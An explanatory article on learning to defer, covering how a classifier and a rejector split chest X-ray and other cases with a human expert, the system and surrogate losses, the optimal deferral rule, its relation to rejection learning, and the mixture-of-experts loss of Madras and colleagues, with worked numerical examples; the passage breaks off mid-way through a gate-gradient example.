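# Learning to Defer to a Human Expert and the Mixture-of-Experts Loss

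## What is learning to defer?

Learning to defer is a machine learning method for dividing decisions between a trained model and a person. For each case, the system chooses which of the two gives the final answer. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017) named the method in *Predict Responsibly*. They also proposed an early way to train such a system, which treats the model and the person as the two components of a mixture of experts, an older design in which a gate distributes cases among several predictors. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) wrote that this approach had failed in experiments because its training objective is hard to optimise. By then, other researchers had replaced that objective with others.

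*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) gives content moderation on large platforms as an existing example of this division of labour. An algorithm removes the easy cases and a team of moderators screens the rest. The paper also suggests triage for radiologists as a step short of full automation. According to Mozannar and colleagues, people who see the model's suggestion on every case rely on it too heavily when it is wrong, and the pair rarely does better than the person or the model alone. Handing each case to exactly one of them avoids this over-reliance, but *To Ask or Not to Ask* (2025) gives an example in which a predictor that combines the human's information with the model's is more accurate than any way of dividing the cases between them.

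### One X-ray, two possible readers

Suppose a hospital wants to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays. Let $x$ be the image and $y$ the correct label, which in general is one of $K$ classes. Here the two classes are "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia". The system has three parts.

The classifier $h(x)$ takes the image $x$ as input, assigns each class $k$ a probability $p_k(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest probability. The rejector $r(x)$ is a second trained rule that also takes only the image as input and outputs 0 or 1. The system uses the classifier's prediction when $r(x)=0$ and sends the case to the radiologist when $r(x)=1$. The radiologist, called "the human" from here on, then gives an answer $m$. Training adjusts the classifier and the rejector but assumes the human doesn't change, which is only roughly true of working radiologists.

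The human may have side information $z$ that the model lacks, such as the patient's history or the results of another test. The rejector must then predict from the image alone whether a human who knows more than the image shows will get the case right. Sometimes the image does contain a clue. Mozannar and Sontag ran experiments on CheXpert, a collection of over 224,000 chest radiographs, with a simulated radiologist who was at least as accurate on patients with support devices as on everyone else. They reasoned that such patients may have a medical history that the radiologist knows. The devices are visible in the image even though the history isn't, so a rejector can learn to send those patients to the human.

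The training data consist of triples $(x, y, m)$ of an image, its correct label, and the human's answer. In medicine $y$ usually comes from people too, so it is easy to confuse with $m$. In the X-ray example of Mozannar and colleagues, $y$ could be the consensus of three or more radiologists, while $m$ is the reading of one radiologist who took no part in the consensus. Nobody records $z$, so a triple with $y$ = "pneumonia" and $m$ = "no pneumonia" shows that the human missed this case but not why. Such data are expensive because every image needs both a reliable label and a separate human reading.

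### The system loss

A loss is a number that measures how badly a system does, and training tries to make it small. In the general form that Mozannar and Sontag use, the system loss is

$$L(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\ell(x,y,h(x))\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\ell_{\text{hum}}(x,y,m)\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big].$$

The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over all cases the system will meet and over any randomness in the human's answers. The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so one of the two terms is zero for each case. If the classifier keeps the case, only the classifier's loss $\ell$ counts. If the case goes to the human, only the human's loss $\ell_{\text{hum}}$ counts, whatever the classifier would have answered.

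Most of the theory concerns the simplest choice of costs, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. This gives the 0-1 form:

$$L_{0\text{-}1}(h,r)=\mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1]\,\big].$$

This quantity is the system error, the share of cases on which the final answer is wrong, whoever gave it. A hospital that also wants to account for the radiologist's time can add a penalty $c(x)$ to the second term, so that the loss on a deferred case is $\mathbb{1}[m\neq y]+c(x)$.

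Papers usually report coverage alongside the system error. Coverage is the share of cases that the classifier decides itself, i.e. the probability that $r(x)=0$. The term comes from work on models that may abstain, where error is defined differently. *Selective Time Series Forecasting via Metalearning* (2026) defines risk in that setting as the average loss over the accepted cases only, so a model can score well by answering very few cases. The system error avoids this problem because it also counts the human's mistakes on the cases the classifier defers.

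To illustrate the possible gain from deferring, suppose 60% of the X-rays are common cases, on which the classifier is right 95% of the time and the human 85%. The other 40% are rare cases, on which the classifier is right 70% of the time and the human 90%.

| Who decides | Common cases (60%) | Rare cases (40%) | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 95% | 70% | 85% |
| Human alone | 85% | 90% | 87% |
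| Classifier on common, human on rare | 95% | 90% | 93% |

The last figure is $0.6\times0.95+0.4\times0.90=0.93$. The team has a system error of 7% at a coverage of 60%, compared with 13% for the better of the two working alone. All of the gain comes from how the rejector sorts the inputs, since deferring at random would give an accuracy between 85% and 87%. A rejector that sorted every input the wrong way would reach 79%, which is worse than either alone, while one that misroutes a tenth of each group still reaches 91.6%.

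### Why training needs a substitute for the error

Minimising the system error directly doesn't work in practice because of how models learn, although it would be the natural way to train the classifier and the rejector.

A classifier of the usual kind is a large formula with adjustable numbers in it, called weights. From an image it computes a score $g_k(x)$ for every class, and it turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one:

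$$p_k(x)=\frac{\exp(g_k(x))}{\sum_{j}\exp(g_j(x))}.$$

Training starts from roughly arbitrary weights. For each weight, gradient descent works out whether a tiny increase would raise or lower the loss, then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it. After many such steps over many examples, the loss is small. This method needs a loss that responds to tiny changes, and a count of errors doesn't. If a small step moves the probability of pneumonia from 0.62 to 0.63, the answer is still "pneumonia" and the count is unchanged, so gradient descent has no direction to follow. Ni, Charoenphakdee and colleagues (2019), in *On the Calibration of Multiclass Classification with Rejection*, call exact minimisation of the error computationally infeasible even for an ordinary classifier. Deferral makes the problem harder because the rejector's output also jumps between 0 and 1, and it multiplies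 the classifier's 0-or-1 error.

So researchers minimise a surrogate loss, a smoother quantity that stands in for the error. The standard one for classifiers is the cross-entropy, which for a single case is

$$-\log p_y(x),$$

the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class. With the natural logarithm, a probability of 0.9 on the right answer costs about 0.11, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. Confident mistakes are very expensive, and every small improvement in $p_y$ lowers the loss, which is just what gradient descent needs.

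A surrogate can still disagree with the error about which classifier is better. Suppose two classifiers each label ten X-rays. The first gives the correct label a probability of 0.51 on all ten, so it makes no mistakes, and its average cross-entropy is 0.67. The second gives the correct label 0.99 on nine images and 0.40 on the tenth, so it makes one mistake, but its average cross-entropy is only 0.10. The surrogate, cross-entropy, therefore strongly favors the classifier that makes more mistakes. This rarely does much harm when a classifier works alone, but a deferral system has to compare a loss for the classifier with a loss for the human, so the scale of each loss also matters.

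### The optimal rule

If we knew the joint distribution of images, labels and human answers, we could derive the best possible pair of classifier and rejector using only the 0-1 loss.

The same image $x$ could in principle come with different labels, so let $\eta_k(x)$ be the true probability that the correct class is $k$ given $x$. The classifier's $p_k(x)$ is an estimate of $\eta_k(x)$. For a given image, there are two options to compare.

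If the system keeps the case and answers $k$, it is wrong with probability $1-\eta_k(x)$. The best answer is therefore the class with the largest $\eta_k(x)$, which is wrong with probability $1-\max_k\eta_k(x)$.

If the system defers, it is wrong exactly when the human is, with probability $1-P(m=y\mid x)$.

The smaller of the two wins. Since every image can have its own decision, doing the best thing for each $x$ separately also minimises the average over all of them. As Mozannar and Sontag prove, the optimal pair is

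$$h^*(x)=\arg\max_k \eta_k(x),\qquad r^*(x)=1 \;\text{ exactly when }\; P(m=y\mid x)\;\ge\;\max_k\eta_k(x).$$

In words: predict the likeliest class, and defer when the human's chance of being right is at least as high as the probability of that class. In the example above, the system keeps the common cases because 0.95 beats 0.85, and it defers the rare ones because 0.90 beats 0.70. (This assumes that all images within a group are equally hard; otherwise the rule would split the groups further.)

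When the classifier and the human are equally likely to be right, either choice gives the same error. The formula sends these ties to the human, whereas *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) gives them to the classifier. Its version of the proof also covers several humans, in which case the rule finds the human most likely to be right on this $x$ and compares that person with the classifier. The rule doesn't require the human's mistakes to be independent of the label. It still works for a radiologist who misses pneumonia far more often than they raise a false alarm, because it uses only the overall chance $P(m=y\mid x)$ that the human is right. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) states this explicitly, and extends the rule to a human whose reliability changes over time by letting that chance depend on the date.

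If each deferral adds a fixed penalty $c$ for the human's time, the system should defer only if the human's chance of being right exceeds the top class probability by at least $c$. The gap on the rare cases is 20 points, so the hospital should keep deferring them as long as $c$ is no more than a fifth of the penalty for an error.

The rule accounts for the expert's side information only through the expert's average accuracy on each kind of image. Suppose that, for one kind of image, a radiologist knows the patient's history half of the time and is right in 98% of cases with it and 70% without it. Given only the image, the radiologist's chance of being right is 84%. If the classifier is right 80% of the time whether or not the history is known, the rule defers all of these patients. A rejector that could see which histories were known would defer only those patients, leave the others to the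 classifier, and reach 89% accuracy. No amount of training on $(x,y,m)$ can recover those five points unless the image helps predict whether the radiologist knows the history.

The rule also provides a test for surrogate losses. The probabilities $\eta_k(x)$ and $P(m=y\mid x)$ cannot be observed directly, so training has to rely on the triples. A surrogate loss is consistent if its exact minimiser, over all possible functions and with unlimited data, also minimises the system error. Cross-entropy is consistent for ordinary classification because its minimiser sets $p_k(x)$ equal to $\eta_k(x)$, so the class it ranks first is the right one to predict. For deferral, the surrogate's minimiser must also correctly determine whether the human is more likely than the classifier to be right.

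### Rejection learning and its fixed price

The idea of letting a machine decline to answer is much older than learning to defer. Chow (1957), who studied machines for recognising printed characters, treated recognition as a statistical decision and gave separate weights to errors, rejections and correct answers. This line of work led to Chow's rule, which is to answer with the most likely class if its probability is high enough and reject the case otherwise.

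In 2016 Cortes, DeSalvo and Mohri, in *Learning with Rejection*, recast the problem in the form that learning to defer would inherit. Earlier methods had mostly trained one predictor and rejected whatever it was unsure of. Cortes and her co-authors trained two functions together, a classifier and a rejector, since with a limited family of models the region one ought to reject may not coincide with the region where the best available classifier is unsure. In the notation used here, their loss for a single case is

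$$\mathbb{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=0]\;+\;c\,\mathbb{1}[r(x)=1].$$

This is the 0-1 system loss with the human's mistake replaced by a penalty $c$. Their definition allows the penalty to vary with $x$, but they then hold it constant for simplicity. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021) reports that a constant penalty is the usual assumption in the field.

The derivation of the optimal rule carries over with one change. Keeping the case has an expected loss of at least $1-\max_k\eta_k(x)$ and rejecting it has a loss of $c$, so the system should reject when the top class probability is below $1-c$. For example, the threshold is 0.8 when $c=0.2$. Only values of $c$ between 0 and 0.5 are of interest. At $c=0$, rejecting every case incurs no loss. Cortes and colleagues note that when $c\geq 0.5$, there is no reason to reject in a two-class problem, because a coin flip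 is wrong only half of the time. With more than two classes, the top probability can fall below 0.5, and *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) interprets the condition $c<0.5$ to mean that a classifier should always reject when its chance of being right is less than even.

The two optimal rules differ only in their threshold for the top class probability, which is $1-c$ in Chow's rule and $P(m=y\mid x)$ in the deferral rule. Deferral can therefore be seen as rejection with the constant $c$ replaced by the human's probability of error on the given case. The system isn't given this probability in advance and has to learn it from the recorded answers $m$.

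How much that matters depends on the human's accuracy. With the numbers from the table, rejection at $c=0.2$ happens to give the right decisions, because it keeps the common cases, where the classifier's accuracy is 0.95, and passes on the rare ones, where it is 0.70. If the radiologist were right on only 60% of the rare cases, rejection learning would still pass them on, since its loss would not change. The system's accuracy would then drop to 81%, below the 85% of the classifier alone. The deferral rule would keep every case and stay at 85%. Madras and colleagues give a similar medical example, in which a model passes melanomas without pigment to a doctor because it is poor at spotting them, but the doctor is even worse. They add that somebody usually still has to decide the cases a model passes on, and that person's loss varies from case to case.

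They also state the exact relation between the two problems as a theorem. Let $\ell_i$ be the classifier's loss on case $i$ and $\ell_{\text{hum},i}$ the human's, and write $r_i$ for $r(x_i)$. With a fixed penalty for each handover, the two objectives are

$$\text{rejection:}\quad \sum_i\big[(1-r_i)\,\ell_i+r_i\,\gamma_{\text{reject}}\big],$$

$$\text{deferral:}\quad \sum_i\big[(1-r_i)\,\ell_i+r_i\,(\ell_{\text{hum},i}+\gamma_{\text{defer}})\big].$$

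If the human has the same loss $\alpha$ on every case, the last bracket becomes the constant $\alpha+\gamma_{\text{defer}}$. Choosing $\gamma_{\text{defer}}=\gamma_{\text{reject}}-\alpha$ then makes the learning-to-defer and rejection-learning objectives identical. Rejection learning is therefore the special case of learning to defer in which the human's loss never varies. For example, if the human is an oracle who is always right, then $\alpha=0$ and the objectives match when the two penalties are equal.

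Under the 0-1 loss, the condition holds exactly only if the human is always right or always wrong. But the rejector depends only on $x$, so the expected losses coincide whenever the human's chance of error is the same for every $x$. For example, if a radiologist errs on 13% of every kind of image, a constant penalty of $c=0.13$ gives the same expected loss as deferring to them, and Chow's rule with a threshold of 0.87 is optimal. In the running example, this radiologist would have the same overall accuracy as the one in the table, 87%, but the best team accuracy would be 91.8% instead of 93%. The 1.2-point difference comes from the rare cases, on which the radiologist in the table is more accurate than their own average.

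## Why train the classifier with the human in mind?

For each case, the optimal deferral rule compares the probability of the most likely class with the human's chance of being right. The simplest way to build a deferral system is to estimate each probability with a separate model and train the classifier without the human's answers. With unlimited data and an unrestricted classifier, no other method does better. The argument for training the classifier with the human in mind therefore depends on what happens when data and classifiers are limited.

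### The confidence method

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, took the simple approach to diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from photographs of the retina. They started with a network that grades the photographs and left it unchanged. They then trained two small networks, one to predict whether the grading network would err on a photograph and one to predict whether doctors would disagree about it. They used disagreement as a stand-in for the doctors' errors, and sent doctors the photographs on which the doctors' predicted advantage over the grading network was largest.

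Doctors alone made errors on roughly 5.5% of the photographs, and the grading network alone on 4%. The best split of the photographs between them lowered the error rate to roughly 3.5%, although the doctors had a lower error probability than the network on only about 5% of the photographs. Part of the gain came from having more doctors read each photograph left to them, which was possible because they had fewer to read. Sorting by the true difference in error worked significantly better than sorting by the predicted difference, so the error predictors could still be improved.

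Mozannar and Sontag describe the approach as a general recipe, the confidence method:

1. Train the classifier on the pairs $(x,y)$, ignoring the human, and take $\max_k p_k(x)$ as its confidence.
2. Train a second model $q(x)$ to predict whether the human's answer is right, i.e. whether $m=y$.
3. Defer when $q(x)\ge\max_k p_k(x)$.

Step 3 makes sense only if both numbers are accurate probabilities. Raghu and colleagues point out that the raw outputs of deep networks are poorly calibrated, so they don't match how often the network is right. A classifier that reports 0.95 but is right only 80% of the time will keep cases that should go to a human who is right 90% of the time.

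This problem disappears with unlimited data and no restriction on the functions. Minimizing cross-entropy then drives $p_k(x)$ to $\eta_k(x)$ and $q(x)$ to $P(m=y\mid x)$, so step 3 becomes the optimal rule and the method is consistent.

The best possible classifier, $h^*(x)=\arg\max_k\eta_k(x)$, doesn't depend on the human, since its formula doesn't contain $m$. Suppose the human is never wrong on some image. The system defers that image, so the classifier's answer to it has no effect and can simply be the most likely class. An unrestricted classifier can give that answer without doing worse on other images, because its answer on one image doesn't constrain its answer on another.

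### When the classifier cannot fit everything

A real classifier computes all its answers from the same weights, so getting better at one kind of image can make it worse at another. It therefore matters which cases the classifier uses its capacity for.

Mozannar and Sontag illustrate this with two groups of cases and a classifier that can only draw a straight line between the classes. The human classifies the larger group perfectly, partly thanks to side information. No straight line separates the classes in that group, but one separates them well in the smaller group. A line trained on all the data would probably fail to separate the classes in either group. It is better to fit the classifier to the smaller group only and use a second line, the rejector, to send the larger group to the human.

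For example, suppose group A makes up 60% of cases and group B the other 40%. The human is always right on A and right 60% of the time on B. The classifier can reach 95% accuracy on one group, but only 50% on the other.

| Classifier fits | Accuracy of classifier alone | Who decides A | Who decides B | Accuracy of team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 77% | human (100%) | human (60%) | 84% |
| Group B | 68% | human (100%) | classifier (95%) | 98% |

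A classifier trained alone fits group A, because that gives it 77% accuracy, compared with 68% for fitting group B. The human is better than this classifier on both groups, so the best rejector defers everything and the team does only as well as the human alone. If the classifier fits B instead, the rejector can send A to the human and leave B to the classifier, which gives a team accuracy of $0.6\times1+0.4\times0.95=0.98$. This is 14 points higher, and no rejector can recover those points once the classifier has been fit to A.

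Okati, De and Gomez-Rodriguez (2021), in *Differentiable Learning Under Triage*, proved that the problem is quite general. Their argument uses the gradient, the direction in which a change of weights raises the loss fastest. Ordinary training stops when the gradient of the average loss over all cases is zero. One can split that gradient into the part from the cases the system will keep and the part from those it will defer:

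$$G_{\text{keep}}+G_{\text{defer}}=0.$$

If $G_{\text{defer}}$ isn't zero, then $G_{\text{keep}}$ isn't zero either, so some small change of weights would lower the loss on the cases the classifier decides. The same change raises the loss on the deferred cases, but that does no harm because the human decides them. A classifier trained on all cases is therefore suboptimal for the team unless $G_{\text{defer}}$ happens to be exactly zero. The proof covers smooth losses such as cross-entropy, but it doesn't show how large the improvement is.

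Training the model for the points it keeps gave a sizeable improvement in a toy experiment. Okati and colleagues generated 72 points from an S-shaped curve that switched between shallow and steep, and fitted a model that could represent only one such curve. The model alone had an average squared error of 0.0053. Deferring the right points to a simulated human reduced this to 0.0020, and training the model for its share of the points reduced it further to 0.0009. Their procedure alternates between training the model on the points it currently keeps and reselecting the points it should keep. On a set of tweets and a set of galaxy images, it produced the lowest test error of all the methods they compared, including that of Raghu and colleagues.

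A specialised classifier depends on its rejector and on the human being available. In the toy experiment, the specialised model's error rose to 0.0031 when it used the ordinary model's deferral rule, which was worse than the ordinary model's error with the same rule. In the two-group example, if the human were absent, the classifier that made the better team would be right on 68% of cases instead of 77%.

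How much can separate training cost in the worst case? Charusaie, Mozannar and colleagues (2022), in *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans*, answered this for problems with two classes. They call it staged training when one first trains the classifier alone and then fits a rejector to it, and joint training when one optimises both for the team. Their bound uses the VC dimension $d$ of a model class, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane, it is 3. With $\mathcal{H}$ as the class of classifiers and $\mathcal{R}$ as the class of rejectors, they prove that

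$$\frac{1}{d(\mathcal{H})+1}\;\le\;\Delta\;\le\;\frac{d(\mathcal{R})}{d(\mathcal{H})}.$$

Here $\Delta$ is the extra system error from staged training under the least favourable data and human, for the best choice of model classes with these dimensions. If the classifier draws straight lines in a plane, the lower bound is 1/4, so staged training lowers accuracy by at least 25 points for some combination of data and human. With $d(\mathcal{H})=1000$ and $d(\mathcal{R})=10$, the worst case is between 0.1 and 1 point. So a very flexible classifier paired with a simple rejector has little to gain from joint training, though it may still need the human for cases the input alone doesn't settle.

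This is a worst-case result that assumes exact optimisation and unlimited data, so we can't use it to predict what will happen on an ordinary problem. But the researchers saw the same trend on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. The advantage of joint training shrank as they enlarged the classifier and kept the rejector's size fixed.

### How much data each method needs

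Mozannar and Sontag compared joint training with the confidence method in 2020. In their first test, they generated 200 random problems, each with two groups of cases. The cases in each group were normally distributed points in ten dimensions, and the classifier and rejector could use only flat boundaries. The human followed the best possible rule for one of the groups. Joint training beat the confidence method by 6.39 percentage points on average, with a 95% interval from 3.71 to 9.06. It did about as well as a system that was given the group of each training case.

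However, joint training beat the confidence method only when the loss dropped the classifier's term on every case the human gets right. With the other two versions of the loss, which kept some or all of that term, it only matched the confidence method. Mozannar and Sontag explain that the classifier is then still trained to fit all the labels, and a flat boundary isn't flexible enough to both do that and adapt to the human.

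The second test used only 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10. The simulated human was perfect on five of the ten classes and guessed on the others, so it was 55% accurate alone. The confidence method reached 62.33% and joint training 70.12%. With the full 50,000 images, the gap averaged only about one point across simulated humans who were perfect on different numbers of classes. Mozannar and Sontag attribute the large gap on the small sample to the confidence method having to train two networks, while theirs trains only one. This advantage differs from the one in the two-group example, and a confidence method whose two models shared most of their weights might capture part of it.

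On tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive or neither, the two methods nearly tied. With a simulated human who was less accurate on tweets in African-American English, joint training reached 92.91% (±0.17) and the confidence method 92.42% (±0.40), so the ranges overlap slightly.

In these three tests, every training case came with a human answer. A hospital is more likely to have many images with reliable labels and only a few that a particular radiologist has also read. Staged training can use all the labeled images because its first stage needs only $x$ and $y$, while plain joint training has to discard every image without an $m$. Charusaie and colleagues quantified this advantage for the case where the model class contains the best possible classifier. Their bound on the system error includes a term for the difficulty of learning the classifier, which for typical model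 classes shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. If 2,000 images have human answers and 50,000 do not, this term is about five times smaller for staged training, though both methods still have to learn the rejector from the 2,000 images with human answers.

Comparing upper bounds doesn't prove that one method is better, but in the CIFAR-10 experiment staged training did outperform joint training when most images lacked a human answer, as the comparison suggested. Pretraining the classifier on the images without human answers, then training jointly on the rest, improved joint training, but it still did worse than staged training when human answers were scarce.

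Mozannar and Sontag had addressed the shortage in 2020. They trained a model on 5,000 images to predict when the human errs, used its predictions for another 50,000 images that lacked human answers, and then trained jointly on everything. They simulated the human as an average annotator, drawing answers from real people's recorded labels. The system was right on 96.29% of test images, compared with 95.09% for the confidence method and about 95.2% for the human alone. Joint training can therefore work with few human answers, provided they are enough to predict the human's errors.

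### When the classifier already exists

All of this assumes that the classifier can be trained. *Two-Stage Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and colleagues, 2023) argues that this is often unrealistic, because the predictor may be a large language model that would take weeks or months to retrain. The survey *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* adds that researchers have to design a joint algorithm for a specific predictor and rejector and can't simply reuse it elsewhere. Post-hoc, or two-stage, methods leave the classifier fixed and learn only when to defer. Researchers are still developing them; *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings* (2026), for example, treats all the predictors as fixed and learns only how to distribute cases among them.

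For a fixed classifier $h$, the best rejector defers when $P(m=y\mid x)$ is at least $P(h(x)=y\mid x)$. Mao and colleagues proposed a family of losses for learning such a rule. With one human, no extra cost for deferring and a cross-entropy form, their loss for a single case is

$$-\mathbb{1}[h(x)=y]\,\log(1-\pi(x))\;-\;\mathbb{1}[m=y]\,\log\pi(x),$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the deferral probability, a number between 0 and 1 that replaces the hard decision $r(x)$ during training. If the classifier is right with probability $a$ on a given kind of case and the human with probability $b$, the average loss is smallest at $\pi=b/(a+b)$. This is above one half exactly when $b>a$. For example, with a classifier at 70% and a human at 90%, $\pi$ settles at 0.56 and the system defers.

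The task becomes even simpler if only errors count. *Learning to Defer for Causal Discovery with Imperfect Experts* (2025) points out that the rejector's choice makes no difference when the classifier and the human are both right or both wrong. The rejector therefore only has to predict which of them is right when exactly one is. This is an ordinary two-class problem, so any standard classification method can be used. However, few cases may be informative. If each is right 95% of the time, exactly one is right in at most 10% of cases, so 2,000 triples contain at most 200 useful ones.

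Another argument for post-hoc training doesn't depend on the resources needed for retraining. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2022) argued in *Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert* that existing joint losses can leave the classifier underfitted when deferring carries a high penalty. Their post-hoc method replaces only part of the deferral loss with a surrogate, which can bring training closer to the real objective.

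Even when the classifier is held fixed, the system still has to estimate where the human is better. Many systems skip this step and defer whenever the classifier's confidence is low. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* (Soen, Thobaben and colleagues, 2026) tested this shortcut with a second neural network, usually a larger one, as the human. On clean data, the shortcut did about as well as the methods that learn a deferral rule. But when the second network was a specialist in some of the classes, the shortcut did extremely badly on a set of skin images, as did the two-stage loss of Mao and colleagues. Methods that estimate how the two networks compare on each input came closer to the paper's new losses, although one of them failed on a set of tissue images.

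A post-hoc method can't move a fixed classifier from group A to group B, however good its deferral rule is. Mao and colleagues prove that their two stages together are consistent, but this guarantee applies only to classifiers that can represent the best possible answer everywhere. In the two-group example, their method would stop at 84%, like any other post-hoc method. A bound from Charusaie and colleagues suggests that this shortfall is small when the classifier is very flexible and the rejector is simple. Very flexible classifiers also usually take the most compute to retrain.

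## How did Madras and colleagues write deferral as a mixture of experts?

In the two-group example, the team does best when the classifier fits only the smaller group. Training therefore has to determine which cases the classifier should learn and, at the same time, which cases to send it. Researchers had faced this problem around 1990 with teams of neural networks. Madras and colleagues adapted the earlier solution to a team that includes a person.

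### The original mixture of experts

In 1991, Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues described a system of several small networks, called components, and another network, called the gate, in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. Each component computes its own answer to an input. The gate takes the same input and gives each component $i$ a share $w_i$, where the shares are positive and sum to one. It computes them with the exponential formula that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities, so gradient descent can adjust them smoothly.

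Much depends on how one scores the result. Let $d$ be the desired output and $o_i$ the output of component $i$. Jacobs and his co-authors compared three error functions:

$$E_{\text{blend}}=\Big(d-\sum_i w_i o_i\Big)^2,\qquad E_{\text{sum}}=\sum_i w_i\,(d-o_i)^2,\qquad E_{\text{mix}}=-\log\sum_i w_i\,e^{-\frac12(d-o_i)^2}.$$

Suppose the target is 1 and two components with equal shares output 0.2 and 1.8. The blend is exactly 1, so $E_{\text{blend}}$ is zero even though both components are far off. Training with this error makes components correct each other's mistakes, and many of them end up contributing to every case. $E_{\text{sum}}$ is 0.64 here, because it is the expected error when the gate picks a single component at random, with the shares as probabilities. With this error, each component has to produce the whole answer by itself. The gate raises a component's share on a case when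 that component's error is below the weighted average and lowers it otherwise, so the components come to specialise.

Jacobs and colleagues found that $E_{\text{sum}}$ worked but $E_{\text{mix}}$ worked better. Under $E_{\text{sum}}$, a component's update is proportional to its share times its distance from the target, so when all the shares are equal at the start, the component that fits a case best changes the least. Under $E_{\text{mix}}$, the update also depends on how well the component fits the case compared with the others, and when all of them are still far from the target, the best one learns fastest.

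Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, set out the probability model behind $E_{\text{mix}}$ and applied it to labels as well as numbers. Component $i$ gives the correct label a probability $P_i(y)$, and the whole mixture gives it $\sum_i w_iP_i(y)$. Once the label is known, Bayes' rule gives the probability that component $i$ produced it:

$$h_i=\frac{w_i\,P_i(y)}{\sum_j w_j\,P_j(y)}.$$

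A gradient step moves the gate's share $w_i$ towards $h_i$, by an amount proportional to $h_i-w_i$.

Jacobs and colleagues tested the design on recordings of four vowels, with 50 speakers for training and 25 for testing. Each component could draw only a straight line between classes. A mixture of four components reached the target training error after an average of 1,124 passes through the data, compared with 2,209 for an ordinary network with six hidden units, and both classified 90% of the test vowels correctly. In every run with four or eight components, all but two or three components ended with a share of almost zero. This is harmless if the remaining components cover all the cases, but a deferral system has only two components, so if the share of one falls to almost zero, the system either never defers or always defers.

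### What changes when one component is a human

Mozannar and Sontag describe deferral as a hard mixture of two components, a classifier and a human, in which the human is fixed. In the original mixture of experts, all the components start untrained and specialise in different cases as they learn. In deferral, only the classifier and the gate learn. The human's answers are already in the training data, so the human's loss on each training case is fixed and only the classifier can specialise.

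The human may also know the side information $z$, which the gate never receives. This has a partial precedent in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts*, where Nowlan and Hinton allowed the gate a different input from the components. In their model, however, the designer chooses the inputs, whereas nobody records $z$.

### From a likelihood to a loss

Madras and colleagues considered two classes and assumed that the human, like the classifier, gives a probability for each. Let $q_i$ be the probability that the human gives to the correct label of case $i$, and let the switch $s_i$ be 1 if the system defers the case and 0 if the classifier keeps it. The probability that the system gives to the correct label is then

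$$P(y_i\mid x_i,s_i)=p_{y_i}(x_i)^{\,1-s_i}\;q_i^{\,s_i}.$$

The exponents determine which of the two factors counts on each case, because any positive number to the power 0 is 1.

Multiplying these probabilities over all the training cases gives the likelihood, and its negative logarithm is a sum:

$$-\log\prod_i P(y_i\mid x_i,s_i)=\sum_i\Big[(1-s_i)\,\underbrace{\big(-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\big)}_{\ell_i}+s_i\,\underbrace{\big(-\log q_i\big)}_{\ell_{\text{hum},i}}\Big].$$

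This is the deferral objective from the comparison with rejection learning, with cross-entropy as both losses and no extra penalty for deferring. (Readers who consult the paper should watch the signs: its symbol $\ell$ is a log-probability in one equation and a loss in another. Here it is always a loss.)

The switch still jumps between 0 and 1, so gradient descent can't train it. Madras and colleagues therefore let the system defer at random, with a deferral probability $\pi(x)$ that a network computes, and minimised the average over the random switch. Since $s_i$ equals 1 with probability $\pi(x_i)$, the loss on a single case becomes

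$$L_{\text{Madras}}=(1-\pi(x))\,\ell+\pi(x)\,\ell_{\text{hum}}.$$

That is $E_{\text{sum}}$ with two components and cross-entropy in place of squared error. It isn't the likelihood of a mixture, which is what Jacobs and colleagues had found to work better. The mixture likelihood averages the two probabilities first and takes the logarithm afterwards:

$$L_{\text{mix}}=-\log\big[(1-\pi(x))\,p_y(x)+\pi(x)\,q\big].$$

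Suppose the classifier assigns probability 0.9 to the correct label, the human assigns it 0.1, and $\pi=0.5$. Then $L_{\text{mix}}$ is 0.69 and $L_{\text{Madras}}$ is 1.20. The two losses are equal when $\pi$ is 0 or 1, and $L_{\text{Madras}}$ is at least as large for every $\pi$ in between. There is still a good reason to prefer $L_{\text{Madras}}$, because in deferral either the classifier or the human answers alone and their predictions are never averaged.

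The human's probability $q$ can be hard to get in practice, since a radiologist may write only "pneumonia". Treating that label as complete certainty gives a right answer zero loss and a wrong answer infinite loss. Mozannar and Sontag point out that the method needs uncertainty estimates from the human. When they re-implemented it for a simulated human who gave only labels, they had to assign one fixed loss to right answers and another to wrong ones.

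### One training step for the gate

The network computes a single number $a$ for each case, the gate's logit, and converts it into the deferral probability by $\pi=1/(1+e^{-a})$. The slope of this curve is $\pi(1-\pi)$. The two losses don't depend on $a$, so the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{Madras}}}{\partial a}=\pi(1-\pi)\,\big(\ell_{\text{hum}}-\ell\big).$$

If the human's loss is smaller than the classifier's, this gradient is negative, so gradient descent raises $a$ and makes deferring more likely. If the classifier's loss is smaller, $a$ falls.

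Take an X-ray that shows pneumonia. The classifier gives pneumonia a probability of 0.6, so $\ell=0.511$, and the human gives it 0.9, so $\ell_{\text{hum}}=0.105$. The gate is undecided, with $a=0$ and $\pi=0.5$. The gradient is

$$0.5\times0.5\times(0.105-0.511)=-0.101.$$

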